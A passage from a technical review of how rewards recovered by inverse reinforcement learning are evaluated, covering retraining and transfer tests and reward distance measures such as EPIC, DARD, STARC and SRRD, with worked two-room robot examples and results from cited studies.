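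Gleave and colleagues found a gap like this in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a small agent steers around a wall to reach a goal. They used the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues to recover two versions of the reward from 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. One version could depend only on the state, and the other on both the state and the action. They then trained new policies on each reward with PPO, using nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall in a different place. The table gives average returns under the true reward, where closer to zero is better.

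| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | Fresh policy, original maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on those adversarial rewards did far worse, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversarial rewards are reasonable on the steps the accompanying policy takes, but not on the different steps a new policy takes while it learns.

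Bad luck in training is an unlikely explanation. PPO did well on the true reward with the same amount of training. For the state-only reward, both ends of the 95% interval for the average return in the original maze round to −27.3, so the nine policies must have failed in nearly the same way. The choice of reward didn't put the adversarial method at a disadvantage either. Gleave and colleagues ran it five times and kept the run with the highest true return, which they acknowledge biases the results in its favour.

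The rewards learned from labels and comparisons passed both tests, which shows that PPO can solve the maze with a learned reward. The result does not allow a fair ranking of the methods, because the training data for these two rewards came from the true reward instead of demonstrations.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to fool evaluators. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches this spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. Even so, policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worse adversarial reward. An error in one small region can ruin a policy if the agent reaches that region during training.

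Training can also do poorly on a good reward, which is the false negative described earlier, and there are signs of this even with the true reward. With the wall moved, policies trained on the true reward averaged −6.59 (95% interval −7.14 to −5.82), while policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons averaged −5.04 (−5.22 to −4.88). The intervals don't overlap. Both sets of policies were scored with the true reward, so training on it must have fallen short of the highest achievable return.

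### Moving the wall and disabling the legs

Gleave and colleagues credit Fu and colleagues with extending the older practice of retraining on a recovered reward to a changed environment. Their maze test is demanding because a policy learned in the original maze runs straight into the moved wall. Fu and colleagues found that only the version of their method with a state-only reward reliably reached the goal in the changed maze. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which had matched their method when the environment stayed the same, failed to transfer.

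This seems to conflict with the −22.7 that Gleave and colleagues later got from a state-only reward with the wall moved, but their reward had already failed with the wall in its original place, so its failure in the changed maze is weak evidence about transfer. It makes sense to run the retraining test first and interpret the transfer score only if the reward passes.

The two groups also used different software and different training algorithms, and such choices can matter a lot. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares PPO with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience and encourages exploration. It recovers a reward with each algorithm, then uses both algorithms to train new policies on each reward. In one of the maze tests, rewards recovered with PPO transferred well and those recovered with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm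 trained the new policy.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the good results of PPO followed by SAC partly to the reward and partly to SAC's ability to explore the new environment. A single transfer score combines these two effects. Testing all four combinations of PPO and SAC can separate them by showing what happens when one algorithm changes and the other stays the same.

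Another common test uses a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The demonstrations show a healthy ant running, and the new policy has to control an ant with two disabled legs. *f-IRL* (2020), a method that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state, recovered a reward from 16 recorded runs. The disabled ant learned to prop itself up on the two bad legs and crawl forward, a gait absent from the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about moving forward, not only the healthy ant's gait. The paper could not reproduce the performance that Fu and colleagues had reported for their own method on this task, so it uses their published figures for comparison.

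*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a baseline, behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions without a reward. The policy then runs in the changed environment without further training. If the cloned policy still does well, success on the test doesn't require a reward.

### When the robot starts to slip

The two-room robot example shows why a transfer test can find an error that retraining misses. In the original environment, C scores 1 because an optimal robot never leaves R and so never incurs the mistaken penalty of 5.

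Now suppose each action has the opposite effect with probability 0.3. A robot that tries to stay in R slips into L 30% of the time. Under A, the best policy is still to aim for R at every step. The robot then ends 70% of its steps in R, so the policy's return is 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. A random policy still gets 5.

Under C, trying to stay in R earns an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 per step, because the robot is fined whenever it slips out. Going to R is therefore no longer worthwhile. If the robot is already there, trying to leave makes the fine more likely, so the optimal policy for C is to stay put in both rooms. From L, this policy reaches R only by accident, and its return under A is 4.69. Its normalised return is (4.69 − 5)/(7 − 5) = −0.16, slightly worse than random.

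B still scores 1.0 because it differs from A only by shaping. Its bonus and penalty depend on which room the robot actually enters, so they cancel however often the robot slips.

A robot that copied the demonstrator's policy would also score 1.0, since moving from L and staying in R is still the best it can do. For this change, training on C is worse than using no reward at all. Cloning is therefore a good baseline. The test is still useful when the cloned policy scores well, because it can expose a reward that leads the agent to change its behaviour when it shouldn't.

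How much the environment changes also matters. Let p be the probability of a slip. Under C, moving from L to R gains 1 immediately, but being in R instead of L adds 5p in expected fines on the next step, or 4.5p after discounting. Moving is worthwhile when 4.5p < 1, or when p is below about 22%. C would therefore get a perfect score in a test with 20% slips, but its score falls to about −0.2 just above the threshold. A test at one slip probability could easily miss this, so an evaluator should try several.

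Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a grid of nine squares. Two of their rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent might slip, the best policy for Cliff is to detour along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4.

### What the original environment cannot guarantee

C failed because it was never equivalent to A, but even an equivalent reward can fail after the dynamics change. For example, a new reward could add to A a penalty of 100 whenever an action that should lead to R ends in L. This never happens in the original environment, so the new reward is equivalent to A there, and no demonstrations from that environment could distinguish the two.

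When the robot slips 30% of the time, aiming for R earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 100 = −29.3 per step on average. Aiming for L earns 0.3, because the robot slips into R 30% of the time without a penalty. A robot trained on this reward therefore aims for L at every step, gets a return of 3 under A and scores −1, the worst possible.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any true reward and any old and new transition probabilities, we can choose any number for each state and action whose transitions have changed. Some reward is then equivalent to the true one under the old probabilities and has those numbers as its expected values under the new ones. If the transitions change everywhere, the original data don't limit the recovered reward's expected values in the new environment at all.

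The proof uses next-state redistribution. For each action whose transitions change, the rewards for its outcomes must satisfy two equations, one that keeps the average reward under the old probabilities and one that sets the average under the new ones. These equations never contradict each other when the probabilities differ, so a solution always exists, even if every outcome was already possible. Suppose moving from L used to fail 20% of the time and now fails 30%. A reward of 61 for getting through and −240 for failing has the same average as A under the old probabilities, 0.8, but an average of −29.3 under the new ones.

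The theorem applies to any data computable from action values, including the policies of optimal and soft-optimal demonstrators. A method that prefers small or smooth rewards would probably not return 61 and −240, but successful transfer would then depend on that preference, not on the demonstrations.

Skalse and colleagues note that their result also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. It doesn't apply to rewards of the form r(s, a), for which shaping becomes a problem. Suppose a method records B as a reward for each state and action, with 10 for pressing "move" in L and −10 for pressing it in R. If somebody swaps what the two buttons do, pressing "move" in L leaves the robot where it is but still earns 10. A robot trained on this version never leaves L and scores −1. A robot trained on the original B still scores 1, because B gives the 10 only when the robot enters R.

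Fu and colleagues made this argument about shaping in 2017. In the unrestricted version of their method, the ideal reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. A robot trained on this reward therefore does best by pressing the button the demonstrator favoured, even if that button now does something different.

They address this by learning a reward that depends only on the current state. They give the discriminator a separate shaping term that can represent what the state reward cannot. They prove that if the true reward is also state-only and the environment meets a technical condition, the recovered state-only reward leads to the right policy under any dynamics. A can be written this way, as 1.11 for every step that begins in R, and that version still leads to the right policy under both slipping and swapped buttons. C cannot be written this way,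 because its fine depends on leaving.

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must be state-only. This holds for rewards of the form r(s, a), because an environment where every action leads to the same place would expose any difference between the actions' rewards. But it fails for rewards that depend on the next state, such as B, which gives the same optimal policy as A under any transition probabilities without being state-only.

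### Testing rewards where the demonstrator rarely went

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines the problem of X, Y and Z in a more realistic form, with many agents that have different rewards in the same environment. An agent mostly visits the states it likes, so its record contains little information about the rest. The method assumes that all the agents' choices are mixtures of a few shared patterns, which lets it fill gaps in one agent's record with data from the others.

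Because the true rewards in these simulations are known, the study can compare them directly with the recovered rewards after applying the same anchor normalisation to both. It reports the correlation separately for states that an agent visited and states that only other agents visited. The second correlation is more informative because it shows whether the method has learned anything about an agent's preferences beyond that agent's own record.

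With 128 agents and 500 recorded decisions from each, the pooled method's correlation on unvisited states was 0.88 in a driving simulation, 0.53 in a navigation task and 0.78 in RecSim, a simulated recommender system. GenPQR, the classification and regression method described earlier, had correlations of 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18 when it learned from each agent separately. With only 100 decisions per driver, the pooled method's correlation was still 0.84, but GenPQR's was −0.10, so its rewards on unvisited states tended slightly in the wrong direction.

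Pooling helps only if the other agents' records contain the right information. To test this, the researchers deleted observations from the agents that contributed most to one pattern in selected states, then compared the result with deleting the same number of observations elsewhere without targeting that pattern. The extra error was concentrated in the targeted pattern, so the loss came more from missing variety than from having less data.

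For the transfer test, they used only RecSim. Each simulated user chooses one of ten items or skips them all, and loses interest in a topic after a set number of clicks (between five and eight). They made each user's favourite topic appear less and less often, which forced users towards choices they had rarely made before. They then predicted how each user would adapt and reported the return as a share of the best possible return in the changed system.

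Behaviour cloning was competitive when nothing changed but got worse as the favourite topic became rarer. The pooled method had the highest return across the changes, and its advantage was clearest when users spent more time in states they had not visited before. For every extra 10 percentage points of time in those states, the share of the best possible return fell by 17.1 points for IQ-Learn, another existing method, and by 17.6 for GenPQR. The pooled method's share showed no clear change (estimated gain of 2.6 points, 95% interval −3.2 to 8.3).

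The other two simulations were less suitable for this test. Their agents already saw most of what mattered to their rewards, so plausible changes didn't cleanly put them in unfamiliar states. Finding a new policy would also have required neural networks, whose training errors could be mistaken for errors in the reward. RecSim is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, which rules out that kind of false negative. However, the evidence for transfer therefore comes from one simulator with eight users, and it remains unclear whether a correlation of 0.53, as in the navigation task, would be high enough to predict behaviour after a change.

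### A guarantee for transferred rewards

Even if the assumptions identify the correct reward, an estimate from finite data will have some error. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much that error harms the policy in the new environment. They assume that the evaluator has expert demonstrations from the old environment and records of behaviour, good or bad, from the new one. The transitions, the discount factor and the weight on randomness may all differ between the two environments.

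The obvious approach, which Hao and colleagues call modular, is to recover the reward first, freeze it and then solve for the new policy, as in a transfer test. But the recovered reward never fits its own equations perfectly, and the second stage treats the remaining error as part of what the demonstrator wanted.

The coupled approach instead solves both problems together. Each environment supplies a Bellman equation. The method chooses action values that satisfy both equations as closely as possible, while choosing a second set of functions to maximise the violations it detects, hence the "minimax" in the paper's subtitle. Under suitable conditions, a small misfit of size ε from the old environment then changes the answer only by an amount of order ε². Errors in estimating the old environment's transitions remain, and they affect both approaches equally.

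Hao and colleagues prove a high-probability upper bound on the regret in the new environment for both approaches. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error in the new action values is at most a term proportional to 1/√n₁ plus a term proportional to 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recorded steps in the old and new environments. The regret is at most a constant times the square root of that sum. Halving this bound therefore takes roughly 16 times as much data from both environments. The constant is larger if the agent looks further ahead, if its choices are less random, or if the best policy depends on actions the agent rarely takes.

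The guarantee requires that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, that the functions the method searches over include the correct ones, and that the old data cover what the new optimal policy will do. If X became unreachable, data from a demonstrator who never went near Y or Z would not meet the last condition.

Most importantly, the guarantee applies to regret under the reward that the anchor normalisation selects. Suppose the true reward is 1.11 for every step that begins in R, but the evaluator assumes that staying has zero reward. Even with unlimited data, the method will recover the version of B that rewards pressing buttons. After someone swaps the buttons, the robot will stand in L pressing "move". It will have almost no regret under the recovered reward but the worst possible score under the true one.

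Hao and colleagues tested both approaches on a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. They used 2,500 expert episodes from the original simulator and 25,000 ordinary episodes from an altered one. With the least random target policy they tried, coupling cut the average squared error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Better value estimates did not lead to much better treatment decisions, at least in this simulator.

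A variant that starts from the modular solution and learns a correction had the same regret, 0.168, but the squared error in its recovered reward was 18.6, against 4.8 for the coupled method and 5.6 for the modular one. Its estimate of the value of giving no treatment was wrong, and because that action was the anchor, the error carried over into every other reward. So even under a shared normalisation, the reward with by far the largest error led to a policy as good as the best of the three.

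## Measuring the distance between rewards

Testing a reward by training a policy on it is slow, and a poor score can result from the training rather than the reward. In a benchmark, an evaluator can instead remove the differences that have no effect on behaviour and then compare the recovered reward directly with the true one. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this approach when a dataset already contains the true rewards, because it requires no policy learning.

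The result should behave like a distance. It should never be negative, and it should be zero between a reward and itself and the same in both directions. It should also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from one reward to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. A metric also requires that two different things are never at distance zero. That requirement is unwanted here, because A and B are different tables that rank all policies in the same order, so the distance between them should be zero. Mathematicians call a measure without this requirement a pseudometric.

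The triangle inequality is useful when querying the true reward takes a lot of resources. An evaluator can build a stand-in for the true reward once and compare every recovered reward with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a recovered reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, then the recovered reward is within 0.15 of the true one.

### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It rewrites each reward in a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. It then measures how closely the two canonical forms correlate. The canonical form is

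r(s, a, s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γ M

where m(s) is the average reward for a step that starts in s, with the action and the next state drawn at random from fixed distributions, and M is the average of m over all states. The draws ignore the transition probabilities, so m(s) includes steps that can't happen in the environment.

The added terms are a shaping term with m as its potential, plus a constant. They cancel any shaping already in the reward. If someone raises Φ(s) by 1, every step out of s loses 1, but m(s) also falls by 1, so subtracting m(s) restores the 1. The change to steps into s cancels in the same way.

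The table shows the calculation for the two-room robot when both rooms and both actions are equally likely.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward from L | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward from R | 0.5 | −5 | −2 |
| Overall average | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Canonical L→L | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.625 |
| Canonical L→R | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.625 |
| Canonical R→R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.875 |
| Canonical R→L | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.875 |

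For example, B's reward of 10 for moving from L to R becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. A and B now match on every step.

The second stage computes the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical forms over a distribution of transitions called the coverage distribution. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. With equal weight on the robot's four steps, the distance between A and B is 0. The correlation between A and C is 0.45, so they are 0.53 apart. By raw Euclidean distance, B was much further from A than C was.

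EPIC also detects the faulty reward from the retraining example, which equals A except that it gives 5 for staying in L. The policy trained alongside that reward scored a perfect 1, but the reward's EPIC distance from A is 0.96, close to the maximum.

If both rewards depend only on the state, the canonical form reduces to γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. EPIC is then the Pearson distance between the two sets of state rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to compare predicted rewards with true ones, and averages the distance over trajectories.

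### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from training on the wrong reward. If D is the distance between the true reward r and the recovered one, the regret is at most

16 K ‖r‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the optimal policies for the two rewards. If one of these policies takes a certain step with probability p at some moment, the coverage distribution must give that step a probability of at least p/K. If the coverage distribution leaves out a step that either policy takes, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

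The bound can be very loose. The robot's four steps each have a probability of 25%, and an optimal robot in R stays there with certainty, so K is 4. For A and C, the bound comes to more than 200, although no policy can lose more than 10. The theorem is more useful for showing that regret must shrink as the distance does, in every environment whose likely transitions the coverage distribution includes. A retraining test measures regret in only one environment. C has no regret in the original rooms, but when the robot slips 30% of the time, training on C leads to a regret of 2.31. An evaluator who saw a distance of 0.53 would have been warned without having to guess which change to test.

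Some researchers consider this sensitivity a fault. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) argues that EPIC can wrongly separate rewards that lead to similar optimal policies. A and C are such a pair. The objection is fair if the reward only has to produce a policy for the original environment, but then a task score is enough.

### How EPIC compared with training results

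Gleave and colleagues first compared rewards on small grids. Dense is a scaled and shaped version of Sparse, so EPIC correctly puts the two at distance 0 even though they look quite different. Path and Cliff, which share an optimal policy unless the agent can slip, are 0.27 apart.

They also built two simpler measures for comparison. One of them, episode return correlation, takes a set of recorded episodes, computes each episode's return under both rewards, and finds the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. This works if every episode starts in the same state, because shaping then changes all the returns by the same amount, but it fails when the starting states vary. If the robot tries each of its four deterministic policies from L, the distance between A and B is 0. If it tries them from both rooms, the distance rises to 0.49, and stronger shaping could push it almost anywhere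 between 0 and 1.

The other measure, NPEC, searches for the scaled and shaped version of one reward that is closest to the other. The search is slow and often fails to find the closest match. In a task where an agent moves along a line towards a target, EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001 for a pair of equivalent rewards, while NPEC gave 0.58 and episode return correlation gave 0.56. The full set of NPEC comparisons took 31 hours. EPIC took less than two hours, and a rougher version of it took 17 seconds.

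The harder test used the PointMaze rewards. The table gives their EPIC distances from the true reward under three coverage distributions, which come from a policy that acts at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
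| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two close to the true reward produced good policies and the two far from it produced bad ones, both in the original maze and with the wall moved. This is good evidence that EPIC can distinguish rewards that produce good policies from those that produce bad ones, but four rewards in one maze aren't enough to show that it ranks similar rewards reliably. With the wall moved, the reward learned from comparisons led to a better policy than the one learned from labels, even though it was farther from the true reward.

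NPEC depends much more on the coverage distribution. It puts the state-only adversarial reward 96 times as far away as the reward learned from comparisons when the transitions come from random behaviour, but only twice as far when they come from the expert.

Researchers now sometimes report EPIC distance along with task returns. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies demonstrators who do the same task in several styles, and learns a reward for each style. In a simulated reaching task, the true reward depends only on how far the fingertip is from the target, so each style's reward had a large EPIC distance from it. Taking the highest of these rewards at each step reduced the EPIC distance. The errors in the separate rewards came partly from favoring a particular style, which the returns alone would not have shown.

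### The distance depends on which steps it covers

Mirage is the exception in the table. Its only error is near a spot behind the wall that the expert and a random policy rarely visit, so it looks better than any learned reward in both columns. Yet policies trained on it failed. The mixture reveals the error because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones then make it wander. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions and acknowledge that no method can detect errors on transitions it never examines.

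Coverage can also hide part of an error. If the robot's steps come from a policy that aims for R 90% of the time, and the canonical forms stay the same, the distance between A and C drops from 0.53 to 0.32. The robot now incurs C's fine on 9% of its steps instead of 25%.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues studied this problem more generally in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They proved that, for a given data distribution, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions where a reward can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Suppose only one recorded step in 1,000 shows the robot staying in L. The faulty reward that gives 5 for that step then has an average error of just 0.005, but a robot trained on it never leaves L. Training moves the agent towards places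 where the learned reward is too high, so the data used to test the reward no longer represent what the agent does. Fluri and colleagues found that penalties for straying from a reference policy, which are common in training language models, don't remove the problem.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) examines systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains policies on it and revises it after seeing how they behave. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward was between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Yet among the rewards written for a task, a smaller distance hardly predicted a better score, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four other simulated control tasks. Narrow coverage may explain part of this result. The 1,024 transitions used for each comparison came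 from a competent policy, so the distance barely reflects how rewards differ in places that only a struggling learner visits. EPIC also doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from, which matters a lot when each policy has a fixed training budget. These rewards came from a language model and not from demonstrations, but an evaluator of inverse reinforcement learning would face both problems.

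*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found a milder disagreement in a tiny simulated room. The EPIC distance of rewards learned from comparisons began to grow after 400,000 training steps, but policies trained from scratch on those rewards showed no similar decline in performance. This may be because the room was so simple that a policy either found the optimum or failed completely, so a slightly worse reward could not produce a slightly worse policy.

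### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's canonical form is designed to average over impossible transitions, because they may become possible in another environment. One reward from the previous section equals A except for a penalty of 100 whenever an action that should lead to R ends in L, which can't happen until the robot starts to slip. Its EPIC distance from A is 0 if the coverage distribution contains only the four possible steps, but 0.46 if the distribution gives equal weight to all eight combinations of room, action and next room.

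However, when a neural network has learned the reward, its values on impossible transitions are mostly arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network has never had data about teleporting, so the reward it outputs is meaningless. EPIC still includes that reward in its averages, which can distort the canonical form of the rewards for ordinary steps.

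Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose the steps to average over. Its canonical form is

r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, u, Y) − r(s, u, X) − γ r(X, u, Y)]

where u is a random action, X is a state that the environment leads to from s, and Y is a state that it leads to from s′. Shaping still cancels. Only the last term can include impossible steps, because Y follows from s′ and may not be reachable from X. Such steps at least join states that are close together. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

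Wulfe and colleagues tested both measures in two simulations, one where an agent must dodge bouncing balls and one where a robot arm reaches for a target. As a check, they made a reward that was correct on possible transitions and random noise on all others. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD, but under EPIC it was 0.64 in the first simulation and 0.53 in the second, using transitions from random behaviour.

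The same thing happened with learned rewards. In the bouncing-balls task, policies trained on a reward fitted to labels did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward. That reward had a DARD distance of only 0.03 from the true reward, but an EPIC distance of 0.69. In the reaching task, a reward fitted to labels led to an average return of 82.3 and one learned from comparisons led to only 32.8, but EPIC ranked them in the wrong order, with distances of 0.18 and 0.17. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064, but that small gap gives little idea of how much worse the second reward was.

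DARD needs a good model of the transitions and assumes they will stay much the same when the reward is in use. Wulfe and colleagues found that it is poorly suited to tasks where nearby steps all have almost the same reward, such as a simulation with short time steps where the reward is minus the distance to a goal. In these tasks, the comparison mostly picks up noise. PointMaze, where EPIC had done well, was one such task.

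### STARC and bounds from both sides

EPIC and DARD remove differences due to shaping and scale, but not those due to next-state redistribution. For example, when the door out of L sticks 20% of the time, the earlier reward that gives 4 for finding the door stuck and nothing for getting through is equivalent to A. Yet its EPIC distance from A is 0.77 if every room-action pair is equally common and the next room is drawn from the environment's transition probabilities. That is farther from A than an unrelated reward would be.

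Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022), in *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, criticised EPIC and DARD as ad hoc and described a wider class of distances with EPIC as a special case. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, then defined a family of distances, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, whose canonical forms remove both shaping and redistribution. Their main example, value-adjusted levelling, is

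c(s, a) = E[r(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′)]

where S′ is the next state, drawn from the environment's own transitions, and V is the value function of some fixed policy under r. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the two value terms remove shaping. The result says how much better an action is than the fixed policy's average in that state. It therefore averages zero in every state, and it is the same reward that anchor normalisation would select with the fixed policy as the reference.

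The next step divides each canonical form by its own size, to remove scale, and the last measures the distance between the results. With the Euclidean norm, and a factor of one half that keeps the answer between 0 and 1, this is

d = ½ ‖ c₁/‖c₁‖ − c₂/‖c₂‖ ‖

With a random reference policy, A, B and C have the same canonical forms as under EPIC, because a robot acting at random is equally likely to end up in either room. The distances are therefore again 0 and 0.53. The distance between A and the reward that gives 4 for a stuck door is now 0.

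Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance limits regret from above and below. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the two rewards, and let W be the gap between the best and the worst possible J₁. For the upper limit, take any two policies where the second reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · W · d

for a constant U that depends on the environment but not on the rewards. For the lower limit, there is always some such pair of policies with a loss of at least L · W · d, for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the worst-case loss to be small. Any other pseudometric with both properties differs from STARC by at most a constant factor in either direction.

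This definition of regret covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. Suppose a robot starts in L, moves to R at once, and leaves R 22% of the time, always coming straight back. It earns 8.33 under A. Under C the fines cancel its gains, so it earns 0, the same as a robot that never leaves L. That second robot also earns 0 under A. Someone using C to choose between policies could therefore switch from the first robot's policy to the second's and lose 83% of the possible range under A, even though A and C have the same optimal policy.

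Skalse and colleagues also object that EPIC's bound on regret scales with ‖r‖₂, which shaping can make arbitrarily large without changing how much policies differ in return. A and B are equivalent, but B's norm is ten times A's, so the bound is ten times looser if B is the true reward. STARC instead measures the loss relative to W, which is the same for both.

### Testing STARC in random environments

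Skalse and colleagues tested how well these distances track regret in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and computed the exact regret between optimal policies for each pair. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for value-adjusted levelling with the same Euclidean norm.

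The experiment covered 223 measures, built from different canonical forms, ways of scaling and ways of measuring the final distance. Eight of the ten best used value-adjusted levelling. Changing the norm to add up absolute differences instead of squared ones raised the correlation for value-adjusted levelling to 0.873, while one combination of norms cut EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. STARC's advantage is convincing for small environments with many random outcomes, where there is plenty of redistribution to remove, but there would be less to gain in a deterministic task.

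The distance is harder to compute in large environments, because the value function has to be estimated. Skalse and colleagues tested it on the simulated reaching task, using a version without the factor of one half, so that the maximum is 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should be at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the error for the shaped copy is so large that an evaluator could not use them to bound regret. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always raises the estimates because the calculation adds absolute values.

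### Which environment the distance is for

Gleave and colleagues argued that no reward distance can set a lower limit on regret that holds in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same under rewards like A and C, so the regret is zero however different the rewards are. STARC's lower limit is compatible with this because it holds for one fixed environment, and the STARC distance changes with the environment. If both of the robot's buttons led to a random room, the canonical forms of A and C would be zero everywhere and their STARC distance would be 0, while their EPIC distance would still be 0.53.

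An evaluator who computes the STARC distance in the wrong environment can miss a dangerous difference between rewards. In the original rooms, the reward with a penalty of 100 for ending up in L by mistake is at distance 0 from A, which is correct because the two are equivalent there. If the robot slips 30% of the time, the canonical form of A is 0.2 for aiming at R and −0.2 for aiming at L, while the other reward's is −14.8 for R and 14.8 for L, so the distance is 1, the maximum. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transitions of the environment where the reward will be used, and computing the distance there requires only samples from it. An evaluator who doesn't know that environment can try several, or use EPIC with broad coverage and accept some false alarms.

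DARD falls between the two because it uses the environment's transitions, but its last term can still depend on impossible ones. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order, whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones can have a positive DARD distance, even though every policy gets zero reward under both.

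### Sparse data and SRRD

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC's value functions take too long to compute. They argue that the point of comparing rewards directly is to avoid long computations, and that evaluating a policy can take about as much work as finding a good one. However, STARC can use any fixed policy, such as random behaviour, and never has to improve it. That avoids the risk of a training run getting stuck, but each new reward still needs its own value function, and the 0.90 for a shaped copy shows how inaccurate the estimates can be.

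Nyanhongo and colleagues are more concerned with missing data. An evaluator often has rewards only for the transitions in a recorded sample. In a grid of 100 squares where the agent moves one square at a time, fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions can occur. EPIC averages over all conceivable transitions, so when some are missing, it doesn't remove all of the shaping. In a simulation with eight states and random shaping, the canonical reward for one step should have been the same every time. Its standard deviation was 0 with full data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

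Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, SRRD, adds four terms to the canonical form:

r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, u, S₁) − r(s, u, S₂) − γ r(S₃, u, S₄) + γ² r(S₁, u, S₅) − γ r(S₂, u, S₆) + γ r(S₃, u, S₆) − γ² r(S₄, u, S₅)]

Here S₁ is the set of states that follow s′, and S₂ is the set of states that follow s, except final ones. S₃ contains every starting state in the sample, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first six terms, counting r(s, a, s′), use only the kinds of steps the agent actually takes, so a sample will usually contain them. The last two terms can involve steps missing from the sample, but the sets overlap enough that the sample should contain some of the steps needed.

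Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the shaping that remains, relative to the size of the rewards. SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that steps of the usual kind are almost never missing. The measure of remaining shaping also divides the error by the number of terms in each method's formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others, so a smaller limit doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error.

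The experiments are more persuasive. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared two samples of rewards that differed only by shaping, so the correct distance was always 0. As the samples grew, SRRD approached 0 sooner than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples never contained more than 10% of conceivable transitions. Under this restriction, SRRD did much better than EPIC, which barely improved on a Pearson distance with no canonical form.

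### Identifying agents from their recovered rewards
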